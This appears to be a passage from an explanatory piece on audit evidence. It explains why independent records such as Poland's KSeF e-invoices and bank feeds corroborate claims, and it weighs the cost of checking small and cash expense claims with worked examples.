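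No record in the table is enough for every purpose, so an auditor may need two or three. For the chairs, KSeF shows that the furniture maker issued the invoice, the bank feed shows that the office paid it, and a count shows that the chairs are there. For consulting, an auditor could speak to the people who supposedly received the advice, but some of them may work for the finance director.

The records also have to come from different people. In March 2016 the trustee Citadelle gave EY two answers. The second seemed to resolve the doubt raised by the first, but it added very little because it came from the same trustee. A reply from OCBC would have been better evidence than more letters from Citadelle.

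### Who pays for small purchases and cash

Checking a claim against these records costs less relative to the amount claimed when that amount is large. Half an hour spent confirming a $5 million bank balance costs almost nothing compared with the balance, but the same half hour costs more than a $32 lunch. Often, someone other than the person who wants the evidence pays for that time.

With clearance, suppliers pay for the software and staff time, while buyers and auditors get a better record almost free. Poland has given its smallest businesses until January 2027 to start using KSeF. Comarch's *Poland sets February 2026 for mandatory KSeF e-invoicing rollout* describes a plan that sets the limits for these businesses at 450 złoty per invoice or 10,000 złoty a month. The delay helps the self-employed, but until it ends, a forger can claim that an unregistered invoice came from a business too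 small to need KSeF.

Phone checks take up the merchant's time as well as the employer's. Suppose a café's customers claim 1,000 of its receipts a year as business expenses, and each call from an employer takes the staff five minutes. If employers check a random 5% of those claims, the café spends about four hours a year on the phone. If they check them all, it spends 83 hours and would probably stop answering. Signed receipts avoid the calls, but the café has to buy a till that can sign them.

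Cash claims are the hardest to check. A signed receipt would help with a taxi fare, but many countries don't require one. Suppose a company gets 2,000 cash claims of $40 each in a year, and 1% are false. The false claims cost it $800, while checking every claim at $20 each would cost $40,000. The company would do better to pay most claims without checking them and check a few at random.

It could instead refuse any cash claim without an outside record, which would stop the $800 of false claims. But if half of the honest employees' taxi drivers couldn't provide such a record, those employees would not be reimbursed for $39,600 they had spent.
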